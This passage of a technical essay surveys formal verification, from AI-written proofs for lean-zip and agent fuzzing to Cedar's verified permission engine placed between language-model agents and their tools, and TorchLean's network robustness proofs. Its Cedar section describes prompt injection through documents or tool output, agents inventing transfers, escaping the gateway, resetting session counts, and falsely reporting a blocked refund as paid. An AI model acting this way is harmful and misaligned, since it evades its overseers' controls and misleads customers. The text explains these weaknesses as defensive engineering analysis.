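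Two formal definitions of C can also disagree. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, who leads the design of seL4, on why his team did not compile the kernel with CompCert. CompCert uses a different logic from the seL4 proofs, and the team could not be certain that both make the same assumptions about C. They checked GCC's output instead.

Verified distributed systems have a similar pattern of bugs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which they found by reading and testing the code. Eleven were in unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk or the users, three in specifications, and two in the verification tools. They found none in the verified protocols. Some of the bugs could crash a server or give a client a wrong answer.

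### How AI agents wrote lean-zip

Experts worked on CompCert's proof for many years. lean-zip is a version of zlib, a C library that many programs use to compress data. It took about a week to produce, according to AI Engineer (2026), and its proofs are 32,000 lines long.

*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) describes the project. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, gave the task to Claude, with little guidance and no special tools for proving theorems. Claude first wrote a readable version of zlib in Lean, which passed the library's existing tests. It then stated and proved theorems about this version before starting on a faster one, to be proved equivalent to the first.

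The main theorem states that decompressing compressed data returns the original. For every list of bytes `data` and every compression level,

size(data) < 1,073,741,824 → decompress(compress(data, level)) = ok(data)

where "ok" means that decompression succeeds. The limit is one gigabyte. It is a side effect of how the AI wrote the proof. Lean accepts a recursive function only if it terminates, and a common way to ensure this is to give the function a supply of "fuel", a number that goes down at each step. The AI chose a limit for which its fuel would suffice.

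When de Moura told an audience in March 2026 that the code was proved for every possible input, he left out this condition. His slides from 8 May still show the theorem with the one-gigabyte limit. Slides from Lean in June show a more general version, in which the caller chooses the maximum output size and the theorem holds for all data up to that size. Such a maximum is useful because a malicious file of a few megabytes can expand to several gigabytes.

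### 105 million runs

Kiran Gopinathan writes on kirancodes.me that he had a Claude agent attack lean-zip. He first removed the theorems and documentation, because an agent that knew the code was verified might give up early. He also removed an optional link to the original C library, so that any bug would be in the Lean code or the software beneath it.

The agent ran 16 fuzzers, which feed a program random variations of input files and check for crashes, together with tools that detect invalid memory access. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks on zlib. The fuzzers completed 105,823,818 runs in about 19 hours. They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they found two other bugs.

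The first was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. The sum is stored in 64 bits, so for n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 it wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes, but the program could read an almost unlimited amount of data into them. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

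The second was a crash in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. An archive's header lists the size of each file inside it, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the number against the size of the archive. A 156-byte archive whose header listed a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the listed size before requesting memory.

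A 156-byte archive with a stated size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes could also trigger the overflow in the runtime. The same unchecked number could therefore trigger both bugs, and it was in a module about which the AI had proved no theorems.

Lean itself, rather than the main theorem, accounts for the absence of memory errors. It requires either a proof that an array index is in range or a check at run time, so even Lean code without theorems rarely corrupts memory. The archive module had no theorems, and its fault was a crash rather than memory corruption. The main theorem rules out a decompressor that silently returns the wrong data, which crash detectors would miss. Csmith could detect the corresponding fault in compilers because it compared their outputs.

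### A compressor that does nothing

The main theorem is also weaker than it looks. Define

compress(data, level) = data
decompress(data) = ok(data)

These functions satisfy the theorem with no size limit, but they save no space and cannot open compressed files from any other program. A less obvious failure occurs if the compressor writes a number with its bytes in the wrong order and the decompressor reads it in the same wrong order. The errors cancel out, so the theorem holds, but no other program can read the files.

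The theorem also leaves open what happens to data that lean-zip's own compressor did not produce. Attackers will usually send data of that sort.

Excluding these failures requires a theorem that relates the code to the file format. Zlib files store data in the DEFLATE format, which RFC 1951 specifies. The essay on lean-zip reports round-trip theorems for raw DEFLATE, gzip and zlib, and Gopinathan mentions proofs about the codes and checksums that these formats use. Neither mentions a theorem that compares lean-zip with a formal version of RFC 1951. Their evidence that lean-zip handles real files is that it passed zlib's tests.

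Senjak (2018) formalised the DEFLATE standard in Rocq, wrote compression and decompression programs, and proved that one reverses the other. He describes his main contribution as a "well-tested formalization of the standard".

A more detailed specification can also have gaps. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decoder in Lean for Zstandard, a newer compression format. At any moment the decoder is in one of a fixed number of states. It looks up its state in a table, outputs the symbol listed there, reads the listed number of bits, and adds them to a base number to get its next state. These are six rows of a small example with 16 states:

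| State | Symbol | Bits to read | Base | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 2 | 12 | 12–15 |
| 2 | B | 2 | 4 | 4–7 |
| 5 | B | 2 | 8 | 8–11 |
| 8 | B | 2 | 12 | 12–15 |
| 11 | B | 1 | 0 | 0–1 |
| 15 | B | 1 | 2 | 2–3 |

The five rows for B lead to each of the 16 states exactly once, so a compressor can always find a B that leads to the state it needs next. Language models proved, in about 20 minutes, that every table the program builds has four properties:

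1. The table has the right size.
2. Each symbol has as many states as its probability requires.
3. The next state always exists.
4. For each symbol in use, exactly one of its states leads to any given next state.

This theorem would catch many mistakes, but not all. If we swap the contents of rows 0 and 2, all four properties still hold, because none of them depends on the order of the rows. But a decoder in state 0 would now output B where the format requires A. A program that never built a table would also satisfy the theorem, which covers only the tables a program does build. The official Zstandard specification includes three sample tables, which the author used as ordinary tests. These tests would catch a program that never builds a table, and probably one that puts rows in the wrong place.

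The essay on lean-zip recommends getting stronger specifications by writing a slow, obviously correct program and proving that the fast one always gives the same result. For the decoding table, this would fix the position of every row. Someone still has to check that the slow program follows the format, but the slow program is shorter and easier to read than the fast one.

### Larger proofs written with AI

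Move is a programming language for handling money on blockchains. Its borrow checker rejects programs that could use a reference to data that no longer exists. For example, a program may not keep a reference to one field of a record after replacing the whole record. Nowacki, Blackshear and colleagues (2026) designed a new borrow checker in *Tracking Borrows with Regular Expressions*. It records which fields lead from one reference to another, and allows a program to overwrite the data behind a reference only if no other reference points to a part of that data.

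They proved in Lean that programs obeying the new rules never use such a dangling reference, and that a checker written in Lean accepts only programs that obey the rules. The production system's checker uses the same design but is separate software, so the proof does not cover it. To connect the two, the team ran the Lean checker on programs from the production compiler's test suite.

This project's Lean code is 39,000 lines long. According to Lean's June slides, it took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases. Ilya Sergey, who led the proof work, still had to come up with the new proof strategies, and the reasoning about function calls alone took two days.

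Other projects have been at least as fast. A Microsoft team used language models to verify about 50 textbook algorithms in F*, another language for verified programs. The team produced over 100,000 lines of proofs within weeks, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Syme's *Lean Squad* (2026) reports that AI agents proved over 1,200 theorems about three existing programs and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. The agents also wrote the specifications, so the number of theorems is less informative than the bugs.

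### Benchmarks for code, specification and proof

The CLEVER benchmark tests all three tasks. Each of its 161 problems has an English description and a formal specification that the AI does not see at first. The AI writes its own specification from the description and must prove that it is equivalent to the hidden one. It must also write a program and prove that the program meets the hidden specification. In the original 2025 evaluation, no system completed all the steps for more than one problem.

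In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) repeated the evaluation with agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, all since overtaken by newer models. Under CLEVER's own rules, the best agent solved 59 of the 161 problems. The hidden specification was arguably wrong in 80 of the 161, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. Few of the agents' failures came from being unable to find a proof. On problems without such defects, the best agent succeeded 96% of the time.

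In 13 more problems, the English description had several reasonable readings. For instance, a request for the largest number in a list does not specify what to return if the list is empty. If the AI and the benchmark's creators choose differently, the two specifications are not equivalent and the AI gets no credit. Asking for several readings at once did not help much. Claude wrote 290 alternative specifications for 105 problems, and only 15 matched the hidden one.

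The equivalence test can also wrongly pass an AI that writes a specification no program can meet. If the hidden specification is also impossible to meet, the two are equivalent, because both are false of every program.

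## Cedar: a verified permission checker in front of a language-model agent

Amazon Web Services (AWS) compares the production version of Cedar, its open-source language for access rules, with a version proved correct in Lean. The team behind Move's borrow checker does the same on a smaller scale. An application sends Cedar's engine a request to perform an action, and the engine allows or denies it. Since December 2025, AWS customers have been able to put this engine between a language model and its tools.

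### Two rules and one request

A Cedar request names a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource, and a context, which holds further data such as the time. Each rule either permits or forbids some requests. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, use the example of TinyTodo, an application for to-do lists. Two of its rules, slightly shortened, are:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"CreateList",
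  resource == Application::"TinyTodo"
);

forbid (
  principal in Team::"interns",
  action == Action::"CreateList",
  resource == Application::"TinyTodo"
);
```

The first rule lets any user create a list, and the second forbids interns to do so. Suppose an intern called Aaron tries to create one:

```
principal   User::"aaron"
action      Action::"CreateList"
resource    Application::"TinyTodo"
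```

The first rule applies, because the action and resource match and it accepts any principal. The second also applies, because Aaron belongs to the interns' team. Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does, so it denies this one. Cedar would allow a user who isn't an intern to create the list. If Aaron asked to delete a list instead, neither rule would apply, and Cedar would deny the request for lack of a permit.

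Rules can also have conditions, such as `resource.owner == principal`. If someone misspells `owner` as `pwner`, evaluating the condition causes an error, and Cedar ignores the whole rule. This is harmless for a permit rule, which then grants no access, but it means a forbid rule no longer blocks anything. Cedar's type checker, called the validator, therefore checks rules against a schema before anyone uses them. The schema lists the kinds of principals, actions and resources, and their attributes.

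### The theorems about the Lean model

The Cedar team wrote a model of the engine and the validator in Lean. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, print the part that makes the decision, which is roughly:

```lean
let forbids := satisfiedPolicies .forbid policies req entities
let permits := satisfiedPolicies .permit policies req entities
if forbids.isEmpty && !permits.isEmpty
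then allow
else deny
```

The main theorems about the model are:

1. If no permit rule applies to a request, the decision is "deny".
2. If any forbid rule applies, the decision is "deny".
3. If the validator accepts a rule, evaluating the rule never causes a type error, provided that the request and the data fit the schema.

The second theorem has a short proof. If a forbid rule applies, the list `forbids` is not empty, so the condition after `if` is false and the result is "deny". The team also proved that the order of the rules doesn't matter, that every function terminates, and that the engine can safely skip rules irrelevant to a request.

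An engine that denied every request would satisfy the first two theorems. They also hold under any definition of when a rule "applies", so they would not reveal a mistake in the definition of `in`, which determines whether Aaron is an intern. The model has to define which requests are allowed and when a rule applies, and people have to read it to judge whether it is right, which is feasible at 1,673 lines.

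The third theorem was much harder to prove. Its proof takes up most of the 4,686 lines of proof about the validator and, according to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*, took 18 person-days. The theorem does not rule out every error. An arithmetic overflow, for instance, is not a type error, so Cedar can still skip a forbid rule that causes one.

### Comparing the model with the production code

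AWS customers run an engine of about 15,700 lines of Rust, not the Lean model. The engine includes optimizations, error messages and a parser that the model leaves out. The team tests the Rust code against the proved model but has not proved the code itself correct.

Disselkoen and colleagues considered two ways of proving the production code itself correct. They could have written all of it in Lean, which compiles to C, but few programmers know Lean, and a bug in its compiler could cause memory errors. They could also have verified the Rust code directly, but in 2024 the tools for this could not handle much of Rust's standard library. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* describes another Amazon team's authorization engine, which was written in Dafny, a language built for verification, and compiled to Java. The team still compared the engine's behaviour with 10¹⁵ samples from production,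 because a proof could not show that the specification matched the existing system.

A test program generates random rules, data and requests, and gives them to both Cedar's Lean model and its Rust code. The model supplies the expected answer, which Csmith did not have.

The program generates a schema first, then data that fit it, then rules and requests about those data. If it chose rules and requests independently, most rules would refer to things that don't exist, and the tests would mainly exercise the error handling. Even with this method, 35.5% of the conditions in a typical run were just "true" or "false". A later generator reduced the share to 9.7%. In 2024 the tests ran for six hours a day and covered millions of inputs. *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026) gives the number as about 100 million a night.

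By 2024 the team had found 25 bugs in these ways:

| Method | Bugs found | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the Lean model | 4 | Validator |
| Comparing the Rust code with the model | 10 | 6 in evaluating requests, 4 in the validator |
| Other random tests of the Rust code | 11 | 8 in reading and printing rules, 3 in the validator |

One of the four bugs found by proof made the validator run forever on certain inputs. Lean requires a termination proof, which exposed the bug. Random testing had missed it because the chance of generating such an input was extremely small.

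The comparison sometimes showed that the model was wrong. For example, the model rejected "::" in IP addresses, where it is legal. In another case, the model and the Rust code measured string length differently, and the team decided the feature was too confusing to keep.

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the random tests missed, all since fixed. In one of them, the Rust code implemented `in` incorrectly, and the tests never generated an input that exposed the error. The theorem that a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule was still true of the model, but the production engine could have incorrectly determined whether a forbid rule applied.

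Neither the proofs nor these comparisons cover the software that passes requests to the engine. In the summer of 2026, GitLab (2026) published an advisory about a fault in a Cedar component for web applications, and OSV's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026) recorded a fault in Cedar's Java version.

### How an agent's tool call becomes a Cedar request

A language-model agent is a program that runs a model in a loop and carries out the tool calls the model generates, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. The model only produces text, which has no effect on the outside world until a program acts on it. AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, checks permissions at that point. AWS announced the feature in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025).

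AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the model as untrusted. A model can make up harmful actions, and it does not reliably distinguish commands from data, so an attacker can hide instructions in a document or a tool's output. System prompts and training reduce this risk but do not remove it.

The agent sends each tool call to a gateway, a server that stands between the agent and its tools. Along with the call comes a token that identifies the logged-in user. From these, the gateway builds a Cedar request. AWS's *Policy Overview* gives the example of a refund:

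| Part of the request | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The login token | user-123, with the username "refund-agent" |
| Action | The name of the tool | process_refund |
| Resource | The gateway | refund-gateway |
| Context | The arguments of the call | order 12345, amount 450 |

The only rule permits this user to process refunds if the amount is less than 500. The engine allows the call, and the gateway forwards it to the refund tool. If the model set the amount to 800, no permit rule would apply, and the gateway would return an error to the agent.

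The model chooses the tool and the arguments but does not write the token, so claiming to act for an administrator does not change the principal. The gateway also hides from the model any tool that the rules would never let the user call.

### What Cedar guarantees about the agent

If every tool call passes through the engine, the engine refuses any call the rules forbid, whatever the model outputs. This guarantee requires no proof about the network, because the theorems cover all requests, including any that a manipulated model might produce. The seL4 proofs cover arbitrary programs in the same way.

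The theorems do not prove that calls pass through the engine. Brooker (2026), in *Agent Safety is a Box*, explains that AWS's runtime lets the agent send network packets only to the gateway. This is ordinary network security, which engineers have to set up correctly. An agent that runs outside that runtime and holds its own password for the refund system could bypass the rules.

According to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, the rules apply only to tools, and the gateway always lets through requests for stored prompts and for resources such as documents. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a mode in which the engine records its decisions but the gateway does not enforce them. This is useful for trying out a new rule, but someone has to remember to turn on enforcement afterwards.

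The trusted base therefore includes the network controls, the gateway, the system that issues login tokens and the Rust engine.

### Mistakes in the rules

According to Cedar's security guide, users are responsible for writing correct rules. A rule can easily differ from what its author wanted, even in AWS's own examples. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the stated requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the rule permits only amounts below $500, so the engine will refuse a refund of exactly $500.

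Automatic analysis can find some mistakes in the rules. Cedar has no loops, so a program can translate them into a logical formula and pass it to a solver, which can find a request with a given property or establish that none exists. For example, one of AWS's faulty rules permits refunds only if the customer's tier is both "Gold" and "Platinum". The solver finds no request that satisfies this rule, so whoever wrote it probably meant "or".

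The analysis can also compare two versions of a rule. Suppose a discount rule excludes limited-edition products, and someone changes the exclusion to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The new rule permits more than the old one, although the extra condition makes it look stricter. For example, it allows an order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule refused.

Neither check would catch the $500 mistake, because the rule is consistent and nobody has written a correct version to compare it with. AWS also lets customers describe their rules in English and has a language model translate them into Cedar. The validator and the solver then check the translation for the same kinds of errors. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a similar process that repeatedly revises the rules until they reach a quality threshold. The customer still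 has to judge whether the final rules match the English description, and whether that description was wise.

### Harmful calls that the rules allow

HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes an agent that looks up a customer's account, makes up a different account number, and transfers money to it. Another agent makes dozens of trades in a loop and exceeds a risk limit. In both examples, each call may satisfy the rules when the engine checks it alone. Similarly, the refund rule above permits two $450 refunds for the same order.

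In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to an agent's earlier calls. A rule can require an approval before a sale, or limit the total amount of several transfers. Such rules are harder to get right. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an agent with a $5,000 limit that requests three $2,000 transfers at the same moment. All three go through if the rule adds up completed transfers, because the total is still zero when each request arrives. The engine refuses the third if the rule adds up requested transfers instead.

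Cedar's automatic analysis does not work on rules about past calls, which also depend on an accurate record of what the agent has done. AWS's *Temporal policies* notes that each record covers a single session and that the caller supplies the session's ID. Starting a new session therefore resets every count.

Some rules now also depend on a learned component. For example, a rule can forbid a call if a content filter's confidence that a message is violent exceeds 0.7. The engine applies the threshold exactly, but the filter may give a violent message a score of 0.6.

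Cedar also does not check whether what the model writes is true. If the gateway blocks a refund, the agent may still tell the customer that the money is on its way.

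## TorchLean: a trained neural network checked in a proof assistant

Cedar's theorems hold whatever a language model outputs, so nobody has to look inside the network. Proving something about a network's own decisions requires reasoning about its weights. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a Lean library for doing this. People can use it to define, train and run a network, and to prove bounds on its outputs. The methods for computing these bounds come from specialised programs called neural network verifiers.

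### Robustness as a formula

A classifier f gives an image x a score f_k(x) for each class k and chooses the class with the highest score. Suppose it puts the image c, whose pixel values are c₁, …, cₙ, in class y. The network is robust around c up to a distance ε if

∀x ( |x₁ − c₁| ≤ ε ∧ … ∧ |xₙ − cₙ| ≤ ε → f_y(x) > f_k(x) for every k ≠ y )

So each pixel may change by up to ε, all of them at once, and y must still have the highest score.

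Verifiers usually look for a counterexample to the desired property. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) writes the question as ∃x (x ∈ P ∧ f(x) ∈ Q), where P contains the inputs under consideration and Q the unwanted outputs. If no such x exists, the network has the property. Many properties other than robustness can be written this way, as long as someone can define P and Q.

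### Intervals

Here is a network with two inputs:

f(x₁, x₂) = relu(x₁ + x₂) − relu(x₁ − x₂)

where relu(z), short for "rectified linear unit", is max(0, z). Let x₁ be between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1. We want to prove that the output is at most 0.3.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lowest and a highest value for each step from those of the steps before it:

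```
                    lowest               highest
x₁ + x₂             0.9 − 0.1 =  0.8     1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2
x₁ − x₂             0.9 − 0.1 =  0.8     1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2
relu(x₁ + x₂)                    0.8                 1.2
relu(x₁ − x₂)                    0.8                 1.2
output              0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4     1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4
```

The output is certainly between −0.4 and 0.4, but this does not prove that it is at most 0.3. An output of 0.4 would require x₁ + x₂ = 1.2 and x₁ − x₂ = 0.8. Each is possible separately, but together they require x₂ = 0.2, which is out of range. The method does not rule out this combination because it tracks only the range of each value, not how values that depend on the same inputs are related.

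### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps that connection. For each value in the network, it computes two linear functions of the inputs, one that is never above the value and one that is never below it. In the example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are always positive, so relu leaves both unchanged. The output is therefore (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is between −0.2 and 0.2. These bounds are exact, and they prove that the output is at most 0.3.

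It is harder if the input of a relu can be positive or negative. Suppose x₁ is between 0 and 0.2 instead. Then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ can both be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.3, and relu is not linear on that range. If z is between l and u, with l negative and u positive, CROWN uses two straight lines:

αz ≤ relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line connects the two ends of the graph, and here it is 0.75z + 0.075. The slope α of the lower line can be any number from 0 to 1. The output is then at most

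0.75(x₁ + x₂) + 0.075 − α(x₁ − x₂)

The largest value of this expression is 0.3 for α = 0, which is no better than the interval bound. It is 0.25 for α = 1 and 0.225 for α = 0.75, the best choice. An extension called α-CROWN searches for good slopes. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a correct bound, so a mistake in the search can only make the bound looser.

### Proof by cases

The output in this second example never actually exceeds 0.2, but no choice of α proves that it is at most 0.21. We can prove this by considering the signs separately:

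1. If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the first relu is 0, so the output is at most 0.
2. If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, the output is 2x₂, which is at most 0.2.
3. If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, the output is x₁ + x₂. Since x₁ ≤ x₂, this is at most 2x₂, and so at most 0.2.

Each split is Gentzen's rule ∨E applied to "z ≤ 0 or z ≥ 0". Once we know the sign of every relu's input, the network is a linear function, and fast algorithms can decide whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution.

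Exact solvers such as Reluplex (2017) and its successor Marabou can keep splitting until every case is settled, and they try to settle each case with linear inequalities before splitting it further. Reluplex's best-known test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 relus, so splitting could in principle produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original checks took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per check.

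### Why the problem is NP-complete

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but a method that could always quickly find one or show that none exists would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

The proof turns logical formulas into networks, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. For example, the clause "a or b or not c" fails only if a and b are 0 and c is 1, so relu(c − a − b) is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The network adds up one such term for each clause, so its output is 0 exactly when the whole formula is true.

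A network's inputs can also be fractions such as 0.5, so we need a second output to exclude them. This output is the sum of relu(x) − relu(2x − 1) over all variables x. Each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1, and positive in between. Both outputs can therefore be 0 exactly when some choice of true and false for the variables makes the formula true. Deciding whether such a choice exists is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

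The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode formulas in a similar way. The organisers knew the right answers in advance, so they could use these networks to check the verifiers for errors.

### Certificates for a small checker

Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it. If a verifier reports that there is none, we have to trust the verifier, which is usually a large program optimised for speed. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a counterexample after reporting one. One tool accounted for 955 of these failures, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one failure.

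The tool in second place, vibecheck, had none. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Vibecheck's record is good, but it comes from testing, and the code has not been proved correct.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that verifiers are generally too complex to prove correct. It recommends that they produce certificates for a much simpler checker, so that only the checker has to be proved correct. The verifier Marabou can produce such certificates. Each one is a tree that records the solver's case splits, with a list of numbers at the end of each branch (*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, 2025).

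Case 3 above shows what the numbers are for. We want to rule out an output above 0.21, and the certificate consists of the multipliers 1 and 2:

```
1 × ( x₁ − x₂  ≤  0   )
2 × (      x₂  ≤  0.1 )
------------------------
    x₁ + x₂    ≤  0.2
```

The checker confirms that no multiplier is negative, that the left sides add up to the output, and that the right sides add up to at most 0.21. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) states the same three conditions in general form as λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = gᵀ and λᵀb ≤ β, where λ lists the multipliers, A and b contain the known inequalities, g is the output and β is the bound to prove. A solver has to find the multipliers, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

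The tree can also contain lemmas. According to *PICID* (2025), a solver can prove a tighter bound at one point in the tree and use it in every case below, which amounts to a cut. Lemmas can sometimes replace case splits altogether.

Marabou has a built-in proof checker. Researchers have since written a separate one and proved it correct with Imandra, an automated reasoning system. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes it as the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

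Certificates can be enormous, because the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of relus. Elboher and colleagues propose using a smaller network, made by merging neurons with similar ranges and replacing them with an interval that covers the resulting error. The certificate then combines a proof that the smaller network has no counterexample with a proof that, if it has none, neither does the original. By modus ponens, the original has no counterexample. In 2025 this was a plan with the main definitions worked out but no evaluation yet.

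### One network with several kinds of numbers

George and colleagues point out that a certificate can be valid but apply to a different computation from the one intended. Engineers typically train a network in PyTorch, a Python library, and export it to a file format called ONNX, which the verifier then interprets in its own way. Each step can change the function the network computes. Suppose a table contains ten class scores for each of ten images, and the network should add a different constant to each class's score. If the program adds the constants by image instead of by class, the table still has the right size and no error message appears.

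TorchLean uses one definition of the network for both running and analysing it. It translates the network into a list of operations, in which each step uses only earlier results. Our example has four:

```
1   input    x₁, x₂
2   linear   x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂
3   relu     of both results from step 2
4   linear   the first result from step 3 minus the second
```

Lean can evaluate this list with different kinds of numbers. Real numbers give the mathematical function that theorems are about, 32-bit floating-point numbers give a computation one can run, and intervals or linear bounds give the analysis described above.

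George and colleagues proved that interval propagation is sound for a selected set of operations. They showed by induction along the list that if the inputs are in their intervals and the rule for each operation is correct, every later value is in its interval too. They also proved that the translation into a list preserves the meaning of a simple class of programs, but they have not yet proved this for every TorchLean program.

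Other tools can supply certificates, and TorchLean treats those tools as untrusted, much as CompCert treats its register allocator. An interval certificate gives a lowest and a highest value for each step. Lean recomputes each range from the previous ones and accepts the claimed range if it is the same or wider. In the first example, it would accept a claim that x₁ − x₂ is between 0.7 and 1.3, but reject a claim that it is between 0.9 and 1.1. The aim is a theorem of this form:

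checkCert(G, Φ, C) = true → Φ(⟦G⟧)

In words, if the checker accepts the certificate C, then the function that the list G computes has the property Φ.

### What TorchLean has checked

One test used a simple classifier for handwritten digits, with 64 pixel values as inputs, ten scores as outputs and no relus. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly. TorchLean certified 318 of the 360 as robust to changes of up to 0.02 in each pixel value, and each check took about 0.03 milliseconds.

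The checker compares the lowest possible score of the chosen class with the highest possible score of every other class. These extremes may occur for different inputs, so the other 42 images may be robust as well. The 318 could also include misclassified images, since a wrong decision can be robust too.

Another test used 30 cases from a benchmark of larger digit classifiers:

| Where the bounds were computed | Method | Cases proved | Total time |
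|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Intervals | 0 of 30 | 6.1 s |
| Lean | CROWN | 6 of 30 | 22.6 s |
| Lean | CROWN with slopes from another tool | 6 of 30 | 14.2 s |
| Another tool, on an ordinary processor | α-CROWN | 13 of 30 | 8.4 s |
| Another tool, on a graphics processor | α-CROWN | 13 of 30 | 7.7 s |

The imported slopes saved time but did not help Lean prove any more cases. George and colleagues expect that proving more would require certificates with tighter bounds for the intermediate steps, or with case splits. The additional cases depend on the other tool being correct until Lean has checked certificates for them.

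The six cases that Lean proved also have a larger trusted base than an ordinary Lean theorem. A compiled Lean program computed the bounds with the processor's 64-bit arithmetic, which Lean's kernel cannot reason about, so the results depend on the compiler and the processor being correct, as with `native_decide`. They also depend on the Python script that translated the networks and properties into a form Lean can read.

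TorchLean includes a bit-level definition of 32-bit arithmetic that supports proofs the kernel can check, but running it is very slow. George and colleagues used it for one stage of the search for a neural controller, in which a program looks for states where the controller's safety condition fails. That stage took about 1,212 seconds, compared with 0.015 seconds in PyTorch. This delay occurs while engineers develop the controller, not each time the controller acts.

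### How large the verified networks are

Specialised verifiers handle much larger networks. The largest in the 2026 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The organisers asked 18 questions about it, allowing changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. But so few of these questions concern VGG16 that the total is almost no evidence of whether the tool can prove anything about a network of that size.

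The number of inputs matters as well as the number of weights. One network in the competition had up to 67 million weights but only two inputs, and another had up to 68 million weights but only five inputs that could vary. The second network generates an image of a car at a requested distance and then estimates the distance from the image. The property to verify is that the requested and estimated distances roughly agree.

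Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, provides clearer evidence about robustness. He trained six image classifiers with a method that makes networks easier to verify, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. These are the results for the three narrower networks:

| Images | Allowed change | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
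| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Image files usually store brightness in 256 steps, so 2/255 is a change of two steps, which is hard to see. Training the network for a guarantee against larger changes, of up to eight steps, made it much less accurate even on unaltered images.

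Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to analyse because they contain more complicated operations. The competition's vision transformers had two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint that works towards bounds for large GPT models.

One language benchmark tests a filter that recognises when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. A language model first turns the user's sentence into 30 numbers, which a small network with about 4,000 weights then classifies. The verifier must show that the small network gives the right answer for every point in a box around the numbers for a sentence and several rewordings of it. The proof does not cover the language model or any new rewording whose numbers fall outside the box. A further problem with verifying a chatbot's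 answers is that nobody can yet write down most of the properties people care about.

### A language for questions about networks

Verifiers in the competition read their questions in a language called VNN-LIB. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists several faults in the first version. It had no exact grammar, so different tools accepted different variants. It allowed only one network with one input and one output. It also could not specify whether numbers were real or floating-point, and had no formal definition of what a question means.

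Version 2.0 fixes these problems. Apart from a line with the version number, our first example could look like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.9)  (<= X[0] 1.1)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -0.1) (<= X[1] 0.1)))
(assert (> Y[0] 0.3))
```

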